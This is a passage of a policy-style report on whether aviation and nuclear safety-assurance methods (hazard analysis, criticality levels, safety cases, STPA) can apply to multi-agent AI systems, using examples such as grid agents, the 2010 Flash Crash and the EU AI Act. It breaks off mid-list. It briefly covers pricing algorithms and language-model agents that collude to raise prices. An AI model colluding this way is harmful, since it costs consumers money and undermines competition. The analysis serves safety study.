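# Applying safety-critical engineering standards to multi-agent AI systems

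## Multi-agent AI systems and how aviation and nuclear engineering assure safety

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can cause death, serious injury or a comparably grave loss. Examples include flight controls, reactor shutdown systems and railway signalling. Before putting such systems into use, the makers and operators of aircraft and reactors must show a public authority that the risk is acceptable. Engineers call this work assurance and have developed its methods over decades. Companies have begun to use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to book travel, write code and negotiate prices, and these agents increasingly interact with one another. Whether groups of agents should face a similar requirement depends on what such groups are and what assurance involves.

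### Agents and multi-agent systems

The agents in question are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written at the Gradient Institute in Australia for that country's industry department, describes two components that a model needs in order to act as well as answer. A harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back as new input. A scaffold gives the model access to particular tools, memory and services. With both in place, the system repeatedly plans a step towards its task, acts and observes what happened. The paper counts a system as an agent only if it has this loop. It uses "planning" to mean output that would look like planning if a person had produced it, and makes no claim about what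 happens inside the system.

A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to work together. Agents can affect one another through messages, calls from one program to another, or files that they both read and write. Several running copies of one agent count as several agents, since each works from its own record of the task. Because one agent's next step can depend on what another has just done, the system can behave in ways that no one could fully predict from any single agent's design.

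Multi-agent systems can arise by accident. Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connected agents across different parts of the business. The main exception was coding tools in which one agent assigns subtasks to others. Yet agents working for different employees may already interact through shared calendars, documents and code. A customer-service agent built for human customers also becomes part of a multi-agent system when a customer uses an agent to contact it.

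### One organisation, several, or none in charge

The options for dealing with a faulty multi-agent system depend on who governs its agents. Reid and colleagues classify deployments by how much governance the agents share, measured for the pair of interacting agents that shares the least.

In a singular setting, one organisation governs all the agents. For example, a company chatbot receives a contractor's request to fly to Sydney for a conference and passes it to a second agent for booking. The chatbot's message leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent fills the gaps with an executive's usual details, and the contractor gets a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Since the company runs both agents, it can fix the fault itself by replacing the free-text message with a form and having the booking agent stop when a field is empty.

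In a federated setting, several organisations operate under agreed rules. For example, a retailer's purchasing agent might negotiate with a supplier's sales agent under a standing contract. Pactum already runs agents that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, though the suppliers still use human negotiators. If both companies use agents, neither can inspect or alter the other's, but they can change the contract and the shared infrastructure.

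An open setting has no common authority. OpenClaw, a free agent program that appeared in January 2026, lets people run personal agents that check in for flights and use companies' customer-service systems on the public web, with no register of acceptable counterparties. Reid and colleagues think the safest policy there is to assume that any counterparty may be hostile. Prior approval is also difficult in an open setting, because somebody has to apply for it. The airline, the retailer and the owner of a personal agent could each apply for their own part, but nobody could apply for the whole system.

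### The chain of assurance, followed through one aircraft function

Standards for safety-critical systems differ by industry, but the order of work is much the same. Engineers identify hazards, grade the severity of their consequences, derive requirements, build the system and check it against them, argue the safety case to an independent authority, and monitor the system in service. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides the work leading to approval into eight finer steps and draws one of its examples from an autopilot's altitude hold.

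Altitude hold keeps an aircraft at a chosen height without the pilot's hands on the controls. Garmin's *Altitude Hold Mode (ALT)* (2026) describes a system in which the pilot presses a key and the autopilot maintains the current altitude, to the nearest ten feet. This matters for safety because of other traffic. Between about 29,000 and 41,000 feet, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allows aircraft to fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically, on conditions that its *Authorization of Aircraft and Operators for Flight in Reduced Vertical Separation Minimum* (2019) explains.

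Engineers first identify the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to loss when combined with unfavourable conditions in the environment. For example, an aircraft may drift from its assigned altitude without anyone noticing, which leads to a collision if another aircraft is in its path. Bloomfield and Rushby give another example, a nose-down movement that nobody commanded. Because loss also depends on conditions outside the system, engineers have to describe those too, including how the airframe behaves, what the weather does, how often the sensors fail, and who will be flying.

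Next, engineers grade each failure by its consequences. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) has five classes, from no safety effect to catastrophic, and the class determines how rare the failure must be and how rigorous the development work must be. Engineers also consider the circumstances of the failure, such as the phase of flight and the weather. Before they count on the crew to step in, they must check that the crew would recognise the problem and could act in time.

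Engineers derive requirements from the hazards, and these must be definite enough to check. For flight at 1,000-foot separation, the US regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires two independent altitude measurement systems and an automatic system that keeps the aircraft within 65 feet of its acquired altitude. Neither requirement specifies how to build the controller. The 65-foot limit restricts ordinary drift, while the second measurement system guards against a faulty reading, in keeping with the FAA's general rule that no single failure may lead to catastrophe.

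A safeguard can also create hazards. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers who add a fire-suppression system to an electronics bay must then analyse what happens when the system fails. They repeat the analysis until the results stop changing.

Developers of aircraft and their systems use *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), published by the engineering standards body SAE International. It refers them to a separate document, DO-178C, for software. For altitude hold, engineers use ARP4754B to decide what the function must do and how much assurance it needs, and programmers use DO-178C to show that the code does it. DO-178C sets out objectives, activities for meeting them, and the evidence needed to show they have been met. The number of objectives rises with the danger a software failure would pose, from 26 at level D to 71 at level A, according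 to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025).

Developers of airborne software must comply with the regulations, but they do not have to use DO-178C to do so. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts the standard as one way of complying and leaves them free to propose another.

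Autopilot checks must cover bad conditions too. The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014) gives examples of normal conditions, such as moderate turbulence; rare normal conditions, such as severe turbulence and windshear; and non-normal conditions, such as a failed engine or a large fuel imbalance. The autopilot must behave safely and predictably in all of them. If the maker intends it for flight at 1,000-foot separation, they must also show that it reaches the accuracy prescribed for that separation.

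Engineers check both that a system meets its requirements (verification) and that the requirements are complete and correct (validation). A controller that stays within its 65-foot limit passes verification, but only validation would show whether that limit is too loose for the airspace.

Aviation has a much better record on verification than on validation. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise find no modern aircraft accident caused by poor verification, and trace the failures to validation and the steps that feed into it. Their worst example is the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which an automatic function called MCAS pushed the nose down in response to a faulty reading from one sensor. The developers had not dealt with the likelihood or the danger of such a fault.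 The clean record of certified software leaves out cases like this, where code correctly implements a bad requirement, but it is still good evidence that verification works for software whose behaviour engineers can specify in advance.

Once the applicant has the evidence, it has to persuade the authority. In many industries it does this with a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software by itself, because whether software is dangerous depends on the system it is part of and what it controls. Approval of altitude-hold software in one airliner does not extend to the same code in another. By that reasoning, an authority could certify a particular system that uses a language model for a particular purpose, but could not certify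 the model as safe in general.

Safety work continues after approval. SAE International refers manufacturers to another document, ARP5150A, for assessing safety in service. A developer who wants to reuse approved software must review its service history. The FAA also expects a plan for resolving any safety-related difficulties, open problem reports or airworthiness directives (binding orders to correct an unsafe condition) that are relevant to the new installation.

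### Nuclear practice and the general industrial standard

Nuclear engineers follow much the same chain, but they emphasize the design basis they start from, which is the set of worst-case events that the plant must withstand. Bloomfield and Rushby give as examples the largest credible tsunami and the biggest object that might strike the reactor building. This approach is efficient because a few extreme events bound a range of possibilities too large to list, but somebody has to judge which events are credible. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that an adequate set would be hard to draw up for AI, where trouble can arise along many more dimensions than earthquake, flood and impact.

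The second emphasis is layered protection. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), Britain (ONR) and the United States (NRC), describes several independent layers of defence, so that safety never depends on a single layer. The regulators also want each technology to be as simple as the job allows, because engineers can work out how a simple device fails. They add that sometimes AI will be the wrong tool, or will need a conventional system alongside it to catch its failures.

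Aviation and nuclear power also assign responsibility differently. An aircraft manufacturer applies for a certificate that covers a whole type of aircraft. In nuclear power, the licensee, the organisation that runs the plant, must show that risks are under control. If a licensee wants an AI system to advise control-room staff, a use for which no specific standard exists, the CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC would expect the licensee to find the closest standards, identify what they don't cover and fill those gaps. This approach may suit AI agents better than aviation's, because the firm that trains a model often doesn't know where others will deploy it.

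Other industries use IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the functional safety of electronic and programmable systems, as a common reference. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes it as the basis for the car industry's ISO 26262 and the railway industry's IEC 62425.

### Safety, reliability and security

In these fields, a safe system can still carry some risk. The National Academies define risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and call a system safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates in that context.

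Reliability is the ability to succeed consistently over repeated trials, but a reliable system can still be unsafe. An autopilot that holds the wrong altitude on every flight is consistent but dangerous. An autopilot that often fails to engage is unreliable, but usually poses little danger if it clearly warns the crew. Carmakers have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for harm that occurs when a system works as intended but meets a situation it can't handle.

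Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish safety, which concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, from security, which concerns the harm the environment may do to the system. An attacker can make a system harm its environment, but aviation engineers still mostly handle safety and security separately. The FAA excludes sabotage from the external events that a safety assessment considers, and SAE International refers developers to another document, DO-326A, for security. This separation is harder to maintain for agents in an open setting, because any routine message from a stranger's agent could be an attack.

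There are more basic reasons to doubt that the chain of assurance will hold. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that engineers do not know in detail how a learned model works, which undermines specification and verification, and that a general-purpose model has no fixed environment, which undermines hazard analysis from the start. Reid and colleagues report that this makes such systems hard to approve inside companies. Risk assessors must list a system's activities before they approve it, but nobody can list those of a broad-purpose agent, and many such agents never get past the experimental stage. Firms that want to deploy one usually restrict what it may do until an ordinary risk assessment can cover it.

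Should those who build and deploy multi-agent systems have to show that the risk is acceptable before the systems are used, as aircraft makers and reactor operators must? And which of the methods that aviation and nuclear engineers use to do this would still work on a group of interacting agents?

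## Which multi-agent systems are safety-critical

Aircraft makers examine a flight-control computer far more closely than a galley coffee maker, because much more can go wrong if the computer fails. Engineers grade an item's criticality by the worst credible consequence of its failure in a particular use, and the grade determines how much assurance work they must do.

The grade depends on how a system is used, so neither the technology nor the industry determines it. A language model that sorts passengers' comments about the food could fail every day without hurting anyone, while the same model advising pilots on altitude could contribute to a collision. Grades can also differ within one industry, since a hospital runs both appointment reminders and infusion pumps. Grading considers only "credible" failures, so engineers leave out those they have good grounds to dismiss. For pumps and valves,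 those grounds come from long experience. Groups of AI agents have a short record, which gives engineers less basis for dismissing a bad outcome.

### How three industries grade functions

In civil aviation, each of the FAA's five severity classes has its own development assurance level, from A down to E. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, instead assigns a safety integrity level (SIL) to a protective function, such as a valve that shuts off gas when the pressure gets too high. Engineers compare the estimated risk without the valve to the risk they can tolerate, and the level expresses how much of the difference the valve must remove. Nuclear engineers use IEC 61226, which sorts instrument and control functions into three categories by their role in preventing or limiting an accident.

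| Level | When it applies | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation A | Catastrophic: two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 software objectives; tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome |
| Aviation B | Hazardous: a few deaths or serious injuries, or an overwhelmed crew | 69 objectives; tests take every decision both ways |
| Aviation C | Major: much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 62 objectives; tests run every statement |
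| Aviation D | Minor: slightly smaller margins or more work for the crew | 26 objectives; no measure of how much code the tests reach |
| Aviation E | No safety effect: inconvenience at most | No objectives |
| SIL 4 | Largest reduction in risk | Tests as for aviation A; mathematical specification; assessors from a separate organisation |
| SIL 3 | Large reduction | Tests take every branch; assessors from a separate department or organisation |
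| SIL 2 | Moderate reduction | Tests run every statement; a separate person or department assesses |
| SIL 1 | Smallest reduction | Tests enter every routine; a separate person assesses |
| Nuclear A | Principal role in preventing an unacceptable accident, such as shutting down the reactor | Duplicate channels, so that no single failure defeats the function; the strictest software standard |
| Nuclear B | Supports or complements category A functions | A less strict software standard |
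| Nuclear C | Indirect role in safety | The lightest requirements of that same standard |

The levels do not correspond exactly. A SIL depends on severity, how often people are exposed to the danger, and whether they could escape it, so a function that protects workers in a rarely visited room may get a low level even though its failure could kill. In aviation, a failure that could kill even one passenger is classed as at least hazardous. IEC 61508 also gives engineers more freedom over methods, since they may skip a technique it highly recommends for their level if they justify the choice. In both aviation and IEC 61508, the level comes with a target failure rate.

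The grades are easier to apply to AI agents than the requirements that come with each grade. Many of the software requirements concern how thoroughly tests exercise the code. The code that runs a neural network is mostly repeated arithmetic, so one test can run nearly every line while checking almost nothing the network has learned. An engineer could therefore have good reason to assign level A to a group of agents, and the agents could pass the level A tests without showing much about how they will behave.

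### High-risk AI in European law

The EU's AI Act has its own category, "high-risk", which only partly overlaps with "safety-critical". According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an AI system can qualify either as a safety component of a regulated product that needs outside assessment or by having a use listed in the Act's Annex III. That list includes employment, education and migration, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Hiring tools are on it because a biased one threatens people's rights, even though its failure would not kill anyone. Aircraft are safety-critical, but they fall mainly under aviation law, and most of the Act does not apply to them directly. The Act also has only one high-risk class, so unlike levels A to E, it does not set stricter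 requirements for a reactor control than for an exam grader.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the European Union's definition of a safety component. The definition covers components whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or whose failure would endanger them. It excludes systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or optimisation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. That exception brings the legal test close to the one engineers use, because a provider cannot exempt a dangerous component merely by describing it as a convenience.

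As of December 2026, the duties on high-risk systems do not yet apply. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its preamble cites late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the delay. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For agents, the exemption will depend largely on whether regulators count a new underlying model as a significant change.

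### Agents that balance an electricity grid

Grid operators must match supply to demand second by second. They could give part of this work to agents, with one for each battery, wind farm and large factory, that agree among themselves on who will produce or use more. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys proposals for agents in power systems and three other engineering fields, and warns that failures in these fields can cause cascading outages and physical harm. Long outages kill people. The Texas health department counted 246 deaths from the winter storm of February 2021, most of them from cold, in a week when millions of homes lost power. Agents that can issue commands to the grid therefore belong at or near the top of any scale of safety-criticality.

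Another agent in the same control room, such as one that drafts next month's maintenance schedule for an engineer to correct, could have a much lower grade. Automatic relays also limit what a bad command can do by disconnecting equipment from the grid before it burns out. But operators should be careful about counting on relays to lower the grade, because disconnecting equipment during a general imbalance can spread an outage.

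*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) examined battery owners who leave their electricity-market bidding to outside software providers. It found that a few providers serve much of the market, and it argues that when supposed rivals share a provider, their bids become correlated because they draw on the same information. The study found no sign of such conduct in the services that keep the grid's frequency steady. On this evidence, agents that only bid in electricity markets raise a competition concern rather than a safety one, even though they work in the same industry as the balancing agents.

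Al-Refai and colleagues call for a graded certification scheme for agents, like those in aviation and carmaking. Grades would help in energy, for example, where a single rule for all AI would be either too lenient for the balancing agents or far too strict for the scheduler.

### Agents that write code, and models with no fixed use

A multi-agent system's safety grade has to depend on what the agents produce, because the agents and their instructions may be almost identical in harmless and dangerous applications. For example, an AI company might have one group of agents write code and another review it. That code might chart the office's energy use, or it might be the monitor meant to stop a customer's robot from hitting someone.

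Under the aviation software standard DO-178C, a program that generates airborne code must meet requirements that match the level of that code, unless someone verifies the output by other means. By the same logic, coding agents would be graded by the most critical software that their unchecked work goes into, and a company could lower the grade by checking the work properly. A second agent's review would count only if the company could show that it catches the first agent's mistakes, which is doubtful when both run on the same model.

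The company also needs to know where the code goes. If it goes into training a general-purpose model, nobody can trace the consequences to a particular use, because customers have not chosen one yet. An assessor could assume the worst use. Bloomfield and Rushby think the Seoul Commitments, safety pledges that AI companies made in 2024, in effect do this by covering hostile users and catastrophic outcomes. But the pledges include no explanation of how those scenarios were chosen, and researchers who started from healthcare, law or education found quite different hazards. Assuming the worst would also mean doing the same work for an email assistant as for an autopilot.

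European law starts from the use that the provider intends. According to the law firm Freshfields, this includes what the provider writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, and the Commission's draft guidelines do not let a provider escape the high-risk class merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. The provider must still describe an intended purpose, even for a product that it sells for almost any use.

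ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, offers a better model. A company may develop a brake chip before knowing which car it will go into, as long as the company records its assumptions about how the chip will be used. The carmaker must then check that those assumptions hold in the actual car. Applying this approach to AI would leave the grading to the firm that builds the application. Bloomfield and Rushby also assign that firm the work of describing the environment and finding hazards. They suggest asking which general claims about a model would help application developers most.

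Those developers need information about a system to set its grade. Under the amended AI Act, if someone turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must hand over documentation, describe known failures and give technical access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly prohibited high-risk use of its system. Suppliers of models to high-risk systems must still agree in writing what information they will provide. So a developer with a contract can get the information it needs, but one who adapts a system against its provider's wishes may have to grade it without some of that information.

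### Petrol prices and harm spread thinly

German petrol stations provide the best-documented case of interacting algorithms that may have harmed the public. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017. It learns from a station's sales, its costs and its competitors' prices, and most buyers let it run without human intervention. The programs respond to one another, though they are much narrower than agents built on language models.

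Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how the software affected margins, the difference between a station's selling price and its costs. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they looked for abrupt changes in behaviour. A summary by two of the researchers, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), describes four markers, including how often a station changed its price and how quickly it responded to a competitor. The team counted a station as an adopter if at least two markers shifted within four weeks, and about a fifth of stations met this test. Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that affect margins regardless of the software, so the team used adoption across a station's brand to predict adoption at the station itself.

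Adoption raised margins by roughly 15%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets of two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. Clark and Ershov put that rise at almost 40% compared with markets where no station had adopted, but Ershov gave 30% in a later talk for the Marketing Science Institute (MSI, 2024), so the exact size is uncertain. Many later texts repeat figures of 9% and 28%, which come from a 2020 working paper by Assad and the same colleagues.

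The pattern suggests that the interaction caused the harm. Where all stations had adopted pricing software, they became more likely to match a competitor's price cut at once, but no more likely to follow a price rise. If competitors match a cut before it wins any customers, stations have little reason to make one. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the firms, and merely adopting such software would not break competition law in most countries. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of collusion between language models, calls the evidence that algorithmic pricing raises real prices "now substantial". It adds that researchers still dispute whether algorithms in simulations truly coordinate or reach high prices as a by-product of how they explore.

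On the aviation severity scale, higher fuel margins have no safety effect. If a station earns 8 cents on each litre, a 15% rise in its margin costs a driver 60 cents on a 50-litre tank. Ten million such fill-ups cost drivers €6 million, but no driver suffers a loss that a safety engineer would record. Severity scales cover death, injury and damage, and do not count small losses to very many people.

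One approach is to add up the losses and convert them into an equivalent number of deaths, using the money value governments already put on preventing a death. Any large retailer's pricing software could then reach level A, so the level would no longer distinguish it from an autopilot. Another approach is to rate each kind of harm on its own scale. ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, rates financial loss, disruption and loss of privacy separately from safety. However, it rates them for the individual road user, so a loss of 60 cents to each of ten million people would still get a low rating.

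Bloomfield and Rushby define "safety" broadly enough to include unemployment, mediocre information and mistrust of institutions, which imperfect AI could cause even without malicious users. Their definition allows assessors to consider such harms, but it doesn't specify how much mistrust is equivalent to a major failure, so an assessor cannot assign a level.

Pricing software is probably better left to competition authorities, who could still borrow the idea of checking software before it is used. Clark and Ershov suggest that these authorities test pricing algorithms in simulated markets and flag any that retaliate against price cuts to keep prices high.

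### A million household assistants

Assistants in a million homes might each decide when to run a 3-kilowatt water heater. If one assistant switches its heater on at the wrong time, the household loses a few cents. But if they all respond to the same price signal by switching on in the same second, demand jumps by 3 gigawatts, the largest sudden imbalance for which grid operators in continental Europe hold fast reserves. That could use up the whole reserve, leaving none to cover a power station that failed at the same moment.

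The FAA's definitions count a set of failures as a single failure unless someone can show that they are independent. Under those definitions, the million assistants would be one system with a single failure that could black out a region, even though an assessor who graded each assistant separately would give every one the lowest level. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out more generally in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers test AI systems in isolation, although errors that are acceptable in one system can compound across many. Ordinary software already fails in this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite it as a reason to include update distribution in assessments of AI services.

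Aircraft engineers avoid the mistake by considering how failures would affect the whole aircraft before they assign levels to its systems and equipment. A company that runs every assistant could do the same for its fleet. The Commission's draft guidelines similarly would classify agents that work through linked actions as one system if together they serve an intended high-risk purpose. This rule would miss household assistants from ten makers, because they have no joint purpose. In an open setting with no common authority, there is no whole system to assess first.

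British regulators have dealt with a simpler version of the problem. Regulations from 2021 require home chargers for electric cars to wait for a random time, by default up to ten minutes, before they respond to a scheduled start or a price signal. The delay is required because many chargers responding at once could endanger the grid, though no single charger does. It is inexpensive and needs no central operator. But officials could write this rule because they knew what a charger does and could foresee how chargers might act together. They have neither advantage with general-purpose assistants.

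### Khlaaf's case for using the standards that exist

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who assessed nuclear and other critical systems before turning to AI, argues that AI developers have caused confusion by using "safety" loosely. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), she distinguishes safety from alignment, which concerns whether a model behaves as its developers intend. She uses the established engineering meaning of safety, under which a model that behaves exactly as intended can still be unsafe as part of a badly designed system. For general-purpose models, she proposes borrowing the concept of an operational domain from automated driving and assessing the model only for stated conditions, which would also give an assessor a specific use to grade.

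In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", meaning the replacement of established safety methods and terms with vague alternatives that make AI easier to sell for military use. Safety-critical and defence systems already have to meet accepted risk thresholds, and Khlaaf and West see no reason to exempt language models. On this view, regulators should enforce each sector's standards on any technology a company brings to it.

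The argument for enforcing existing standards is persuasive for the power grid. A utility that replaces a proven controller with a group of agents should not face a lower standard because the agents are new. But enforcement helps only in sectors that already have such standards, and many agent systems fall outside those sectors. For example, competition authorities usually investigate pricing after harm has occurred, and product safety law mostly covers household devices individually.

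Coding agents fall into the same gap, as Khlaaf's own work illustrates. In 2022 she and colleagues at OpenAI published a hazard analysis of Codex, an early model for writing code, that covered social, political and economic hazards as well as technical ones. Established methods of hazard analysis were flexible enough for a product outside any regulated sector, but OpenAI did not need anyone's approval of the analysis because no public authority had to approve a general coding tool before its release.

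## Hazards that arise between agents

Engineers need to know what could go wrong with a system before they can grade it. A group of agents can cause harm even when every agent does what its developer specified, so looking for parts that might break, as engineers mostly do with pumps and valves, is not enough.

### Hazard, failure and system boundary

A component fails when it stops meeting its specification, whereas a hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to a loss, depending on outside conditions. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) tell analysts to assume the worst such conditions. They define a loss as anything stakeholders find unacceptable, from a death to a leak of private data.

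A leaking brake line is a failure, while an aircraft coming too close to another object on the ground is a hazard. The leak could cause the hazard, but so could a wet runway or a misjudged turn. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts not to list component faults as hazards, because people who start from brake leaks easily overlook the other causes.

Analysts also have to decide where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas recommend including the parts that the designers have some control over. The designers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind and may have no say over where the nearest city is, but they can control whether radioactive material gets out. The release is therefore the hazard, and the wind is part of the environment.

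A hazard can exist when nothing has failed. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices disabled the rental cars during the crossing, and the ferries could not unload until tow trucks came. The devices and the ferries worked as designed, but apparently nobody had considered them together.

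The same thing can happen inside a single project. Leveson and Thomas attribute the loss of the Mars Polar Lander to sensors on its landing legs, which gave false signals as the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this noise, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

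On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the two US market regulators, investigated and published their findings that September. Those findings form the main part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

The main share indices were already down more than 4% that afternoon, according to the official summary reproduced in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) quotes the regulators' description of the program's rule, which was to sell at 9% of the volume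 the market had just traded, regardless of price.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, soon joined the selling. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the official figures for what followed. Between 2:41 and 2:44, the combined selling drove the futures down about 3%. Other traders, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Then, between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders mostly passed the same contracts back and forth, trading more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

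This trading raised the volume, which made the mutual fund's program sell faster. The indices fell another 5–6% in a few minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly after a brief automatic trading halt.

The hazard was that programs kept selling after most buyers had left the market, which could happen without any program malfunctioning. The mutual fund's program stayed below its 9% target, and its order made up only 1.3% of the 5.7 million contracts traded that day. *sec cftc issues report on may 6 2010* (2010) reprints the regulators' lessons that interaction between automated selling programs and trading algorithms can quickly drain a market of liquidity (the ability to sell without moving the price much), and that high volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity in volatile conditions. The selling program in effect used volume, which was a poor measure that afternoon, to gauge how much the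 market could absorb.

People have disputed this account ever since. Rooney (2010), in *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, reported that one large investor's software triggered the crash. Euromoney's *Securities trading* found that some people in the business were not convinced by the regulators, and suggested that the circular trading might not explain the crash. In 2015, US authorities also charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating E-Mini prices that day by placing large orders he did not intend to fill. It is hard to say how much the mutual fund's order, the circular trading and Sarao each contributed, because nobody can rerun the afternoon with one of them removed.

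### Six failure modes in groups of language-model agents

The trading programs of 2010 followed fixed rules, whereas agents built on language models pass one another free text, which gives them more ways to go wrong together. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report from the Gradient Institute, describes six failure modes for agents governed by a single organisation. It warns that agents that are each safe on their own may be unsafe as a group.

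| Failure mode | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading errors | One agent makes an unexpected mistake, and the agents after it build on the result without checking | A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as 105K, and other agents order materials, rearrange the factory and book trucks |
| Communication failure | A message loses or changes its meaning on the way from one agent to another | A grid agent reports that a substation is "stable"; a public-information agent announces that power is back, and the surge in demand overloads the substation |
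| Shared blind spots | Agents built on the same model make the same mistake on the same input | Five fraud-detection agents all miss a new kind of fraud |
| Conformity | Agents repeat and reinforce a confident claim that none of them has checked | A planning panel adopts the first agent's social-media campaign and ignores trade shows |
| Poor models of other agents | An agent acts without allowing for what the others know or are about to do | One agent orders stock for a surge in demand while another raises the price by 250%, which ends the surge |
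| Mixed motives | Each agent pursues its own target at the expense of the whole | Agents for several business units settle on a plan for a shared deadline that suits none of them |

Reid and colleagues offer these examples as illustrations, not as real incidents. Only the first clearly starts with a failed component. The substation was stable in the engineers' sense of the word, and the trouble arose because the second agent used the word differently. The stock agent and the pricing agent each responded reasonably to the same forecast.

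Shared blind spots and conformity need different remedies, though they can look identical from outside because in both cases the agents agree on a wrong answer. Agents with a shared blind spot would make the same mistake even if they never exchanged a message, so the developer has to change the agents. Conformity spreads through messages, so it should weaken if each agent has to commit to an answer before seeing the others'.

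Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' goals instead. Agents may fail to cooperate when they share a goal (miscoordination) or have different goals (conflict), and agents that ought to compete may cooperate (collusion). The six mechanisms in the table are probably more useful to a company checking its own agents, since each involves something the company can test or change. Hammond and colleagues' categories are better suited to markets such as the German petrol stations, where the problem is that agents coordinate successfully.

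### Failed parts and unsafe control

Engineers have long used two methods to look for hazards. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list a system's components, ask how each could fail, and trace the effect on the whole. In fault tree analysis, they start from an unwanted event and work backwards through the combinations of earlier events that could produce it. For example, they might trace a burst tank to high pressure and weakened metal, the weakened metal to corrosion, and the corrosion to moisture.

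Both methods divide the system into pieces and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas say this works only if the components operate independently and behave the same way alone as they do in the whole system, there are no feedback loops, and interactions can be studied two at a time. These assumptions were close enough to the truth for older electromechanical equipment, but they fit agents poorly because an agent's next output depends on the messages it has just received. The trading programs of 2010 also violated the assumption of no feedback, since the selling program reacted to trading that its own orders had set off.

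FMEA and fault trees are still useful for crashed servers, lost connections and misread charts. An experienced analyst can also add an event such as "agent misunderstands message" to a fault tree. But the analyst has to think of that event first, and a method that starts from broken parts offers little help in finding it.

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), engineers treat safety as a control problem. They ask who or what keeps the system within safe limits and how that control could go wrong. The method has four steps, which Leveson and Thomas illustrate with an aircraft's automatic brakes.

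The first step is to agree on the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Analysts then restate each hazard as a safety constraint. For example, the hazard that aircraft fly too close together becomes the constraint that they must keep a minimum distance apart. Leveson and Thomas suggest no more than seven to ten hazards at this stage, so that a reviewer can see what is missing.

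In the second step, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram that shows who can give commands to whom and what feedback comes back. It can include software, people, companies and regulators. Each controller has a process model, which is the information about the system's state that it bases its commands on. A command shown in the diagram may not be obeyed. For example, pilots sometimes disobey air traffic control and may be right to do so.

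Analysts then take each command and look for situations in which it would be unsafe. There are four kinds of unsafe control action:

- The controller does not give a command that the situation requires. For example, the automatic brakes do not engage after landing.
- The controller gives a command that is dangerous in the situation, such as braking during a normal take-off.
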